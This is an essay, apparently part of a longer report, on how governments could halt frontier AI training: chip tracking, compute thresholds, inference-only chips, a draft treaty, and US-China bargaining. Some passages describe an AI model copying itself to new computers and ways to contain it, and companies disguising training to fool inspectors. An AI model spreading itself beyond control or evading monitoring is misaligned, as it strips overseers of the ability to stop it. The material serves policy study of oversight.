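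But a bill drafted before a crisis may not cover the crisis that occurs. The published copy of the Kill Switch Act has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. This is probably why Lieu could introduce it just two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, and may also explain the bill's exclusion for testing. Congressional staff could look for such gaps now by checking each draft against past incidents and hypothetical ones, such as a model that copies itself to another country's servers or a company that refuses to report. They should also ask who would receive the first warning and whether that person could reach the Secretary on a Sunday.

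## How a halt to AI training would be carried out

Frontier models are currently trained in only a few data centres, where a halt would have to be enforced. OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate data centre in Texas, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian told Nautilus, a science magazine. A data centre of that size is hard to hide, whereas researchers can change employers and training methods can be sent by email. Most plans for a halt therefore target the chips.

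The production of AI chips depends on a few firms. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and a single German firm, Zeiss, supplies the mirrors for them, according to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an essay in Mint by Fithian and two Berkeley colleagues. *Measured from the feed* (2026) reports that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic production. An inspector at an advanced packaging plant would therefore see mostly AI chips, while one at a logic factory would have to sort them from chips for phones and laptops.

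### What a government could do in days, months and years

The quickest step is for the government to tell AI companies to stop training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, starts with a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. To make the ban easy to enforce, the government could require companies to use all their compute for customer inference.

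Companies can already interrupt their own work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has installed monitoring that triggers an automatic pause if staff can't resolve an alert about a model's behaviour within 30 minutes. Developers also save copies of a model throughout training, so a company that stops for a month can continue from the last copy. A short halt therefore causes fairly little disruption, but a company can also easily resume training in secret.

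A longer halt could not rely on the companies' promises alone. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a system in which governments find the world's AI chips, bring all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres and forbid training above a compute threshold. They also track new chips and restrict research that would make the threshold less effective. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

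Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the technology for each step in an earlier paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. A high grade means that no technical obstacle remains, a medium grade means that real-world use would take significant effort, and a low grade means that nobody has a working prototype or that important details are still undefined. They call these grades preliminary and didn't estimate how long each step would take, so the times in the table are rough guesses.

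| Step | How soon | Technical readiness in 2025 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order known data centres to stop training | Days | High | A company can resume from a saved copy |
| Set a compute threshold | Days, if the law allows it | High | It goes out of date |
| Trace chips through sales and shipping records | Months | High | Smuggled chips have false records |
| Inspect data centres and limit connections between chips | Months | High | Military sites; disguised training |
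| Move scattered chips into monitored sites | Months to years | Medium | Owners have to give them up or move them |
| Shut down chip factories | Weeks to months | High | Enormous cost |
| Inspect factories that stay open | Months | Medium | Only a few countries have them, and all must agree |
| Track leading researchers | Months | High | Some may move to countries that refuse to take part |
| Define and police forbidden research | Months to years | Medium | AI systems can do research too |
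| Build location or usage controls into chips | Years | Low | Most existing chips lack them |

### Finding the chips

Chips that companies bought openly should be fairly easy to find. Fithian points out that a business spending $10 million on computers will report the purchase to the tax authorities, because it would otherwise lose a large tax saving.

Smuggled chips are harder to trace. On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers reached China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about the buyers. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to use mobile networks against chip smuggling, notes that investigators usually reconstruct such routes months or years later. It also cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the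 three months to July 2025. Assuming each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that is about 25,000 chips. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so smuggling on this scale could supply enough, although the buyers would still have to bring the chips together.

Chinese developers are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

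Some better checks may be available soon. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who is using them and for what, considering only methods that officials could put in place in about a year. In 2025, Barnett and his co-authors gave location tracking built into chips their lowest grade, but an early version would probably catch ordinary smugglers long before the technology could withstand a government determined to defeat it. Barnett also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, which would leave fewer places to search.

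### Telling training from inference

To leave existing AI services running during a halt, inspectors need a way to tell training from inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange updates to its parameters, whereas chips used to answer users' questions can work in much smaller groups. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips, or measure a data centre's power use and network traffic from outside. Barnett and colleagues considered controls of this kind ready in 2025, but gave low grades to software and chip features that would check the computation itself.

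Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model spends much of the run attempting tasks, which is inference, and the developer's software then updates its parameters from the results. A company could pass off much of this work as ordinary service to customers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors inside the companies who can read staff messages and work logs could catch such cheating without new hardware.

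Governments that trusted none of these methods could cut the power to the chips and let inspectors confirm that it was off. That would be convincing, but it would also end the services that businesses and the public rely on.

### Stopping the supply of new chips

Barnett and colleagues also consider a complete stop to the production of advanced AI chips. Rival governments could verify the stop fairly easily, because chip factories are large and use a lot of electricity. The paper suggests that a stop that began early enough might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips.

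Shutting down the chip factories becomes less useful with every month of delay, because a government would still have to deal with the chips already made. When the paper appeared, forecasters expected the world's AI compute to grow tenfold in two years. If they were right, it has already grown about fivefold.

### How long a fixed threshold would last

A compute threshold is a crude rule, but officials can apply it before anyone knows what a model can do. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer it to tests of dangerous capabilities because a test can't find a failure that nobody thought to look for. The paper, whose authors include a member of the campaign group PauseAI, proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits built into chips, a registry of chips and their users, and laws on production and export. The authors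 admit that some of the hardware isn't ready.

The limit on training might be 10²⁵ operations, for example, and the limit on a cluster's speed might be 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training limit in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

The difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of k each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take

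C / kᵗ

after t years. Barnett cites estimates of k from 3 to 60. With k at 3, what took 10²⁵ operations takes 10²⁵ / 27, or about 4 × 10²³, after three years. With k at 60, the requirement falls that far in about ten months, and after three years it is about 5 × 10¹⁹.

Smaller training runs need fewer chips. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hundred such chips would take about eight years to perform 10²⁵ operations but less than four months to perform 4 × 10²³. A single chip could perform 5 × 10¹⁹ in a day and a half.

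Developers have trained models with more than 10²⁵ operations for years without a catastrophe, so a limit at that level leaves a margin of safety. How long the margin lasts depends on how many operations a dangerous model would need and how quickly training becomes more efficient. A model that needed 10²⁸ operations today would come under the limit in a little over six years if the number required fell by a factor of 3 each year, and in about 20 months if it fell by a factor of 60 each year.

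Regulators can lower the limit as training becomes more efficient. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel do so whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, borrows an idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and proposes fixing the time a cheat would need to reach a dangerous level, rather than the amount of compute. Under such a rule, the limit would have to tighten as training became more efficient. But with a lower limit, officials would have to monitor smaller clusters, and therefore many more owners. If someone could train a dangerous model on one gaming computer, a limit on compute would be of little use.

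### Restricting research

Barnett therefore thinks that a halt of more than a few months would need some limits on research. Governments could forbid work that makes training more efficient and regularly interview leading researchers about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government would find it hard to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

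*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds a check in which inspectors would examine permitted training runs for methods that seem new. Someone who secretly did banned research on a small cluster might still need a large, monitored cluster to use the resulting method, and inspectors could spot it there. The check fails if the violator also has enough hidden chips for the training.

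Restrictions on people also do little to stop AI systems from doing research, especially since these systems take relatively few chips to run. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this is already becoming a problem. But new training methods need testing, often on a large scale, so keeping researchers off big clusters would slow research by both people and AI.

### Chips that can run a model but not train one

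In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years on frontier training. Manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to making inference-only chips.

During inference, when a model answers a question, its parameters stay the same. In training, chips also have to work backwards from each error to calculate how every parameter should change, a step called backpropagation. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations backpropagation requires, so that even a large number of these chips would be impractical for training. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that the chips could also be limited to running models that had passed safety tests.

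Governments would register and monitor existing chips while manufacturers produced replacements, then phase the old ones out. Scientists could still use some chips capable of training AI for declared research at sites under international control. This plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other is doing so.

An extreme kind of inference-only chip already exists. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, on which the Toronto start-up Taalas has permanently etched a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Taalas claims the chip is 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but nobody had published an independent test when the article appeared. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) presents a similar design, which is still only research, and estimates that a wide range of larger models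 would be affordable. At four bits each, the HC1's parameters take up 4 gigabytes. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, so each would need roughly 250 chips of that capacity.

The authors say that countries would keep the economic benefits of existing AI. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, also expected a pause to have little effect on AI companies' growth, because current models could keep serving customers. He told the Los Angeles Times this on 14 September (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026), when calls for a slowdown had just cut Nvidia's share price by 3 per cent and Intel's by 6. By contrast, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent when it announced a short delay to its next model. None of this is much evidence of what stopping for ten years would cost. The authors accept that a pause would slow AI's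 advance, which is its purpose, and that today's leading developers could become monopolists unless governments regulated them.

Chips that can run AI models but not train them would be difficult to design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that manufacturers design today's inference chips to be good at inference, but generally don't try to make them bad at training. If a chip lacked operations needed for training, a company might find it impossible to work around the gap, but a state with skilled engineers might manage it. The paper therefore considers such chips more useful for regulating domestic companies, whose employees might also report cheating.

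AI Central's *Tools For The Job* explains that some new inference systems use ordinary graphics processors (GPUs), which can also train models, to read a user's prompt, and specialised chips to generate the reply. Unless manufacturers replaced the GPUs too, a permitted inference centre would be full of the hardware that the pause is supposed to remove. Etching a model into a chip also makes its flaws permanent. After the June jailbreak, Anthropic was able to add a new classifier to Fable 5. A company could do the same for a model etched into a chip, but it couldn't retrain the model itself.

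Training methods could also improve a great deal in ten years. Even if the compute needed fell only threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 over the decade, and a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take two. The paper concedes that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The pause would probably need strict limits on research to last close to a decade.

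### Land and electricity

State and local governments can restrict data centres without regulating AI. Texas paused approvals in August 2026, and voters in some places voted on local measures that November, but neither the pause nor the local measures were aimed at frontier training.

Restrictions on new data centres can slow the growth of compute and give officials more time. They don't stop a company from training on chips it already has, and Stargate was running before Texas paused anything. A company refused permission in one county can often build in another, or abroad. Planning rules also treat a frontier training run much like any other use of a large building. Utilities could cut power to a site in an emergency, although data centres usually have backup generators.

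A bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would outlaw building more AI computing capacity across the United States, along with related exports, according to Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which opposes the bill. A ban on building could make a training halt harder to sustain. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* would pause frontier research but needs more data centres to deliver its economic benefits, according to Semafor.

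### If the model already exists

A halt is much harder to enforce once a company has trained a dangerous model. Training may take 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few, and its weights might fit on a portable drive. Officials who had been watching a handful of large data centres would have to monitor every small cluster able to run it.

Ordering the company to delete the model wouldn't solve the problem. Developers keep many copies during training, on different chips and at different stages, and no one knows how to prove to another government that all of them are gone. Barnett notes that an insider could extract a copy more easily than an outside thief. He would respond to such a model by monitoring the developer's inference and watching for attempts to move the weights, but someone might have copied them before the monitoring began.

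If a model's weights become public, its built-in safeguards offer little protection. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a forum post, argues that users can remove a published model's safety training for a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model.

A model that could copy itself to new computers would be even harder to stop. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing its internet address to find the hardware it is using, and imposing stricter identity checks on cloud computing and online payments to limit its spread. If it stayed in a few data centres, staff could switch it off. If it reached large numbers of personal computers, the remaining options might include shutting down parts of the power grid or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics. Barnett and colleagues say it's unclear whether even these measures would work.

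### Losing the option to halt

Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI into four groups, and judges how easily they could undo each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Untracked existing chips; untracked chip production | Ways to defeat monitoring |
| Compute threshold | More efficient training; new methods, including longer inference | Training spread across many small clusters; failed research limits | None |
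| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate by itself | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society's dependence on AI; shifts in world power | Companies' influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The losses he considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy indefinitely. Losses involving chips or inspections are easier to reverse, because chips wear out and a government can change its mind about inspections. Officials with limited time should probably worry most about the next dangerous model and the next large gain in efficiency, though tracking hardware helps with both.

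He may be too optimistic about companies' influence. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of them run for years, and investors who expect revenue from ever more capable models to cover the cost will resist a halt.

Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do. His immediate recommendations are much milder than a halt. They include tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them and requiring companies to report their models' capabilities.

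### Would a halt store up a sudden jump?

Critics object that chips would keep improving and accumulating during a halt, so developers could make a huge leap when it ended. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that a longer halt would lead to a larger leap, and that fear of this leap might stop governments from ever lifting the halt. If the supply of training-capable compute doubled every year, developers would have 32 times as much after a five-year halt as when they stopped.

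Governments could prevent much of the jump by lifting the halt gradually. In this example, they could double the permitted size of a training run every six months, which would spread the increase over two and a half years and let evaluators study each new generation of models. The hardwired pause would prevent more of the jump, because manufacturers wouldn't be making the training chips, but it might not prevent all of it. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts blog suggested that compute will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI. Discoveries about training could also accumulate unless governments restricted research too.

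A gradual restart works only if governments stay in control of it. If a halt collapsed suddenly, every developer could use the larger stock of chips at once. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between two countries, finds that as the stock of compute grew, a country that cheated could catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. The other country would then have less time to respond.

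## Acting when rival states may not

A government that could halt its own developers might still be afraid to, because developers in other countries could carry on. Mike Johnson gave this reason for rejecting a moratorium. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, argued that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi Jinping's advisers could make the same argument about the United States, and their case would be stronger because American companies are ahead.

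### The race as a game

Whether the objection holds depends on what each government believes about the danger. Suppose two states each choose whether to stop developing more capable AI or to continue. If only one continues, it gains an advantage worth A and the other loses the same amount. If both continue, neither gains on the other. Continuing also risks a catastrophe in which each state would lose D. The probability of that catastrophe is r₁ if one state continues and r₂ if both do. r₂ is probably higher than r₁, because states in a close race have less time for safety work.

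Let A be 10 and D be 100, in arbitrary units. The table compares an official who thinks the risks are low (r₁ = 5 per cent, r₂ = 8 per cent) with one who thinks they are high (r₁ = 20 per cent, r₂ = 25 per cent).

| What the states do | Low risks | High risks |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 each | 0 each |
| One continues alone | 5 for that state, −15 for the other | −10 for that state, −30 for the other |
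| Both continue | −8 each | −25 each |

If the risks are low, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by continuing, getting 5 rather than 0 if the other stops and −8 rather than −15 if the other continues. Both therefore continue and end up with −8, although both would have preferred to stop together.

If the risks are high, a state that expects its rival to stop will want to stop too, because continuing alone would bring it −10. Mutual restraint is then stable. The condition is

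r₁ × D > A

which in this example means a risk above 10 per cent. Someone who believes that whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it has no reason to want to win the race.

However, a race is also stable when the risks are high, because a state that stops while its rival continues gets −30 instead of −25. Each state's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. With these figures, a state should stop if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will. If it rates losing the race at −50 instead of −10, it needs to be about 82 per cent sure. An official who dreads Chinese dominance can therefore still favour an agreement, but will want much better inspections before signing one.

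Persuading only one government may achieve nothing. If Washington believes the high figures and Beijing the low ones, Beijing will continue, and Washington will then do better to continue as well, unless a second competitor adds a great deal of danger. If r₂ were 35 per cent instead of 25, for example, Washington would do better to stop even if Beijing carried on. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can cut corners on safety to go faster, and found that extra competitors and more enmity between them can raise the danger.

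Inspections can also change a sceptic's choice. If inspectors would catch cheating early enough to cut its advantage from 10 to 4, continuing alone would have a payoff of −1 even at a 5 per cent risk.

### What stopping alone buys

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese, at 4 to 8 months. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around 6 months.

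A slowdown wouldn't delay AI progress any more than a halt would. If American companies with a seven-month lead worked at half speed and Chinese companies kept their current pace, China would catch up in 14 months. The frontier would then be seven months behind where it would otherwise have been, the same delay a full stop would have caused.

But the Chinese companies might slow down, because they learn from published American research and can train their own models on American models' answers. If having less to copy halved their speed, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. A seven-month lead may also represent more progress than it used to. If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR estimates, a rival without equally good AI would need longer to catch up.

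A state that stole an American model's weights could eliminate the American lead immediately, then start improving the model while American development was stopped. A government planning to stop alone should therefore secure the weights first.

Access to chips also affects the gap. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, that Chinese companies had ordered few of them, and that China's own chip industry was probably many years behind. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. But if the United States won't sell chips to China, President Trump told reporters, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The restrictions may also make an agreement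 harder to reach. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China threatened countermeasures that week.

Six or seven months would be long enough to investigate a worrying model or improve a company's security. METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks. But six or seven months would probably not be long enough to learn how to control superintelligence, which the MIRI researchers think could take decades. Barnett concludes that almost any kind of restraint can last only if states can check on one another. Even if the United States and China halted together, MIRI estimates that developers elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years.

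### A treaty against superintelligence

The MIRI researchers therefore drafted a treaty that they hope nearly every country will join. It would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10²³ operations.

These limits are strict enough that the treaty would have forbidden DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

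Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At full speed, 16 such chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. But they would pass 10²² operations in about a week, so someone could try to carry out medium-sized runs secretly, without approval.

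To find hidden chips, governments would combine sales records, measurements of electricity use, satellite images and tips from whistleblowers. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. They would also check that approved training runs used only methods on an official list.

The United States and China would be the initial members of an Executive Council, which would have to agree unanimously on any new measure. The council would approve inspections of suspected secret sites. If approving an inspection counts as a new measure, either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would still have its spies and satellites, and could treat a veto as grounds for suspicion.

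Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. The drafters justify this by comparing a single superintelligence, built by anyone, to a large nuclear war. They cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent but note its failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too.

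The drafters acknowledge that a treaty would have drawbacks. People would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to track researchers. The drafters reply that without a treaty, superintelligence could put one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That reply is fair only for someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive soon.

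Time is a more serious problem. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons followed nine years of on-and-off negotiation. The MIRI plan would start with exchanges of information and build up to the full treaty. This gradual approach is easier to begin but may take too long if the danger is two years away.

The draft has also become outdated since November 2025. It leaves existing models in use because the drafters assumed that none could do much to automate AI research. A year later, METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The drafters acknowledge that such models would call for more intrusive inspections than they describe.

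### Smaller bargains

States could agree more quickly on a channel for reporting AI incidents, because neither would have to give up an advantage. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that one state should notify the other when an AI agent breaks into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Hugging Face attack had hit a Chinese company, Triolo's rule would have covered it, but the channel Chan expected might not have.

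Triolo points out that each government would first need a law requiring its companies to report serious incidents. In July, OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing until days after the attack began, so Washington could not have warned anyone. A channel could keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an American attack, but it would not make the models safer.

States could also agree on red lines, things that no AI system may do or that nobody may use AI for. On 22 September 2025 the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced an appeal for such limits at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 politicians and scientists had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026 but let them choose the limits. They suggested several, including bans on AI that copies itself without human control and on using AI to design biological weapons.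 Governments should find such bans easier to accept than a halt, because few of them want a model that escapes. But a company could obey a ban on self-copying while training a model capable of it, and inspectors might not discover that capability until the model copied itself.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council days later that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the council on 23 September 2026, the day Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit. The council can't force the United States or China to stop, because each has a veto. It could be useful after the two had reached an agreement, because its resolutions can bind all other states. In 2004, for example, it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists.

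A matched slowdown comes closer to a halt. Each country would slow its developers by an agreed amount for as long as the other did the same. For example, both could adopt Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. Neither would have to trust the other for long, since a country that discovered cheating would have lost only a few months and could speed up again. In the game, dividing the bargain into short rounds makes A smaller in each round.

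But an equal wait would preserve the American lead, so Beijing might demand something in return, perhaps more chips. The two sides would also have to agree on when a wait had begun, and inspectors could establish that only with access to the companies' training records.

### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to restrain one another even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI has to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and could eventually bomb the data centre. They think states can already make this threat, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. To keep the threat from leading to accidental war, they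 want states to spell out in advance how they would escalate and to build data centres far from cities.

In the game, the threat reduces what a state can expect to gain by continuing alone. It requires no trust, and a state can make it without waiting for the other side to negotiate. Any treaty needs a way to respond to a country that openly breaks it, and the MIRI draft's last resort is also disruption.

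The main objection is that rivals may not know when to act, because the start of an intelligence explosion may not be as easy to recognise as a missile launch. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, was unsure how much AI had sped up progress there. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, and might attack over a false alarm or miss a real intelligence explosion.

Sabotage may also achieve little. After a cyberattack that ruined a few weeks' work, a developer could resume from a saved copy. The owner of a finished model can keep copies of its weights elsewhere. Lasting damage would probably require destroying buildings, and an American president might well treat the bombing of a data centre in Texas as an act of war. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to scatter and hide its chips, which would make a later treaty much harder to verify.

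Deterrence also does not stop a gradual advance in which no single step seems worth a war. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Two states that deterred each other from a sudden bid for dominance could still both build such a system a few years later. The threat of sabotage is more useful as a last resort to back up an agreement than as a substitute for one.

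### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described them as part of trade consultations. The Biden administration had held one such meeting in Geneva in May 2024.

On 25 September the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one calls the technology AI. Both say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions slowing down.

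Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent set more specific aims for the dialogue. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up a direct line for serious incidents. Sharing test methods could matter a great deal, because Chinese officials are more likely to believe a dangerous result that their own scientists have reproduced.

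At the summit on 19 November, Trump said he opposed global rules that could stifle AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing security risks and to keep the technology under human control. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

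The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He said of super intelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super." He gave no details, but this was a real change from two months earlier, when he had called the danger a hoax.

Bessent also announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI launch major military action by itself. Neither government put this in a written statement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither has explained how it would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, supports the idea but told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve each target is technically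 involved in the decision but has little time to question the recommendation. The understanding also doesn't cover what AI companies do in their own data centres.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be near the limit of what relations between the two countries would allow. China is behind, he said, but close enough to believe it can catch up. In the terms of the game, both governments still behave as if A were large and r₁ small. Bessent insists on keeping the American lead, and Xi has called for human control but has not offered to slow Chinese developers.

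Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and a new dispute over chips or minerals could easily end the talks on AI as well.

### What a private actor can do

Private groups have helped rival states trust each other before. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, and American scientists went there to operate them. The experiment showed that Moscow would accept foreign monitors at a secret site, when the two governments could not agree on monitoring a test ban.

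Engineers could try something similar with AI. An American and a Chinese university could each let the other's staff inspect a small cluster of chips. One side would try to disguise a training run, and the other would try to detect it. The engineers would learn which inspection methods work before diplomats had to rely on them. They would need legal advice first, because American export controls can apply to technical information shared with a foreign colleague.

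Scientists can also discuss what their governments can't yet say officially. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought leading Chinese and Western researchers together since 2023. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants proposed red lines that included a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. Officials in each country can learn from such meetings whether experts in the other take the danger seriously, which affects how likely they think the rival is to stop. The meetings are weaker evidence about the rival government itself, because scientists don't set policy in either country.

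Private citizens shouldn't try to negotiate an agreement themselves. The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for Americans to deal with a foreign government over its disputes with the United States unless the US government has authorized them. No one has ever been convicted under it, but an accusation could discredit a campaign.

Campaigners who have no contacts in China can work on what their own government would need. The incident channel depends on a domestic rule that companies report incidents, which Congress can pass without Beijing's agreement. Researchers can also draft treaty language in advance, as MIRI did, and test it against difficult cases such as an inspection that one side wants to veto. A campaigner with strong evidence of danger can publish it in Chinese, with instructions for repeating the test. That may do as much to bring about a halt as another meeting in Washington,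 because evidence that persuades only one government could lead it to race harder.

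## How acting on an alarm can go wrong

In 1939 and 1940 a few physicists warned the American and British governments that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany might build one first. The warnings were unusually successful, and both governments ended up trying to build the bomb themselves, for fear of a German programme that turned out to be weak.

### The letter and the memorandum

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, helped Albert Einstein draft his August 1939 letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. Einstein warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, but he had little evidence that Germany was trying to build one. He noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines, and that a senior German official's son was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

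More than two months passed before Roosevelt heard the case, according to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, presented it on 11 October. Roosevelt worried about finding the money, but Sachs persuaded him at breakfast the next day. The president set up a committee to study uranium, and its first research grant was $6,000.

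In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memorandum for the British government. Many physicists thought a bomb impractical because natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) suggested separating out the other 0.7 per cent, uranium-235, a possibility that others seemed to have overlooked. Frisch and Peierls estimated that any lump of uranium-235 heavier than about a pound would explode, and that a bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. They also described how to set it off and what the radiation would do to people downwind. They said their only uncertainty was this critical size, and that officials could settle it by having a small amount of uranium-235 separated.

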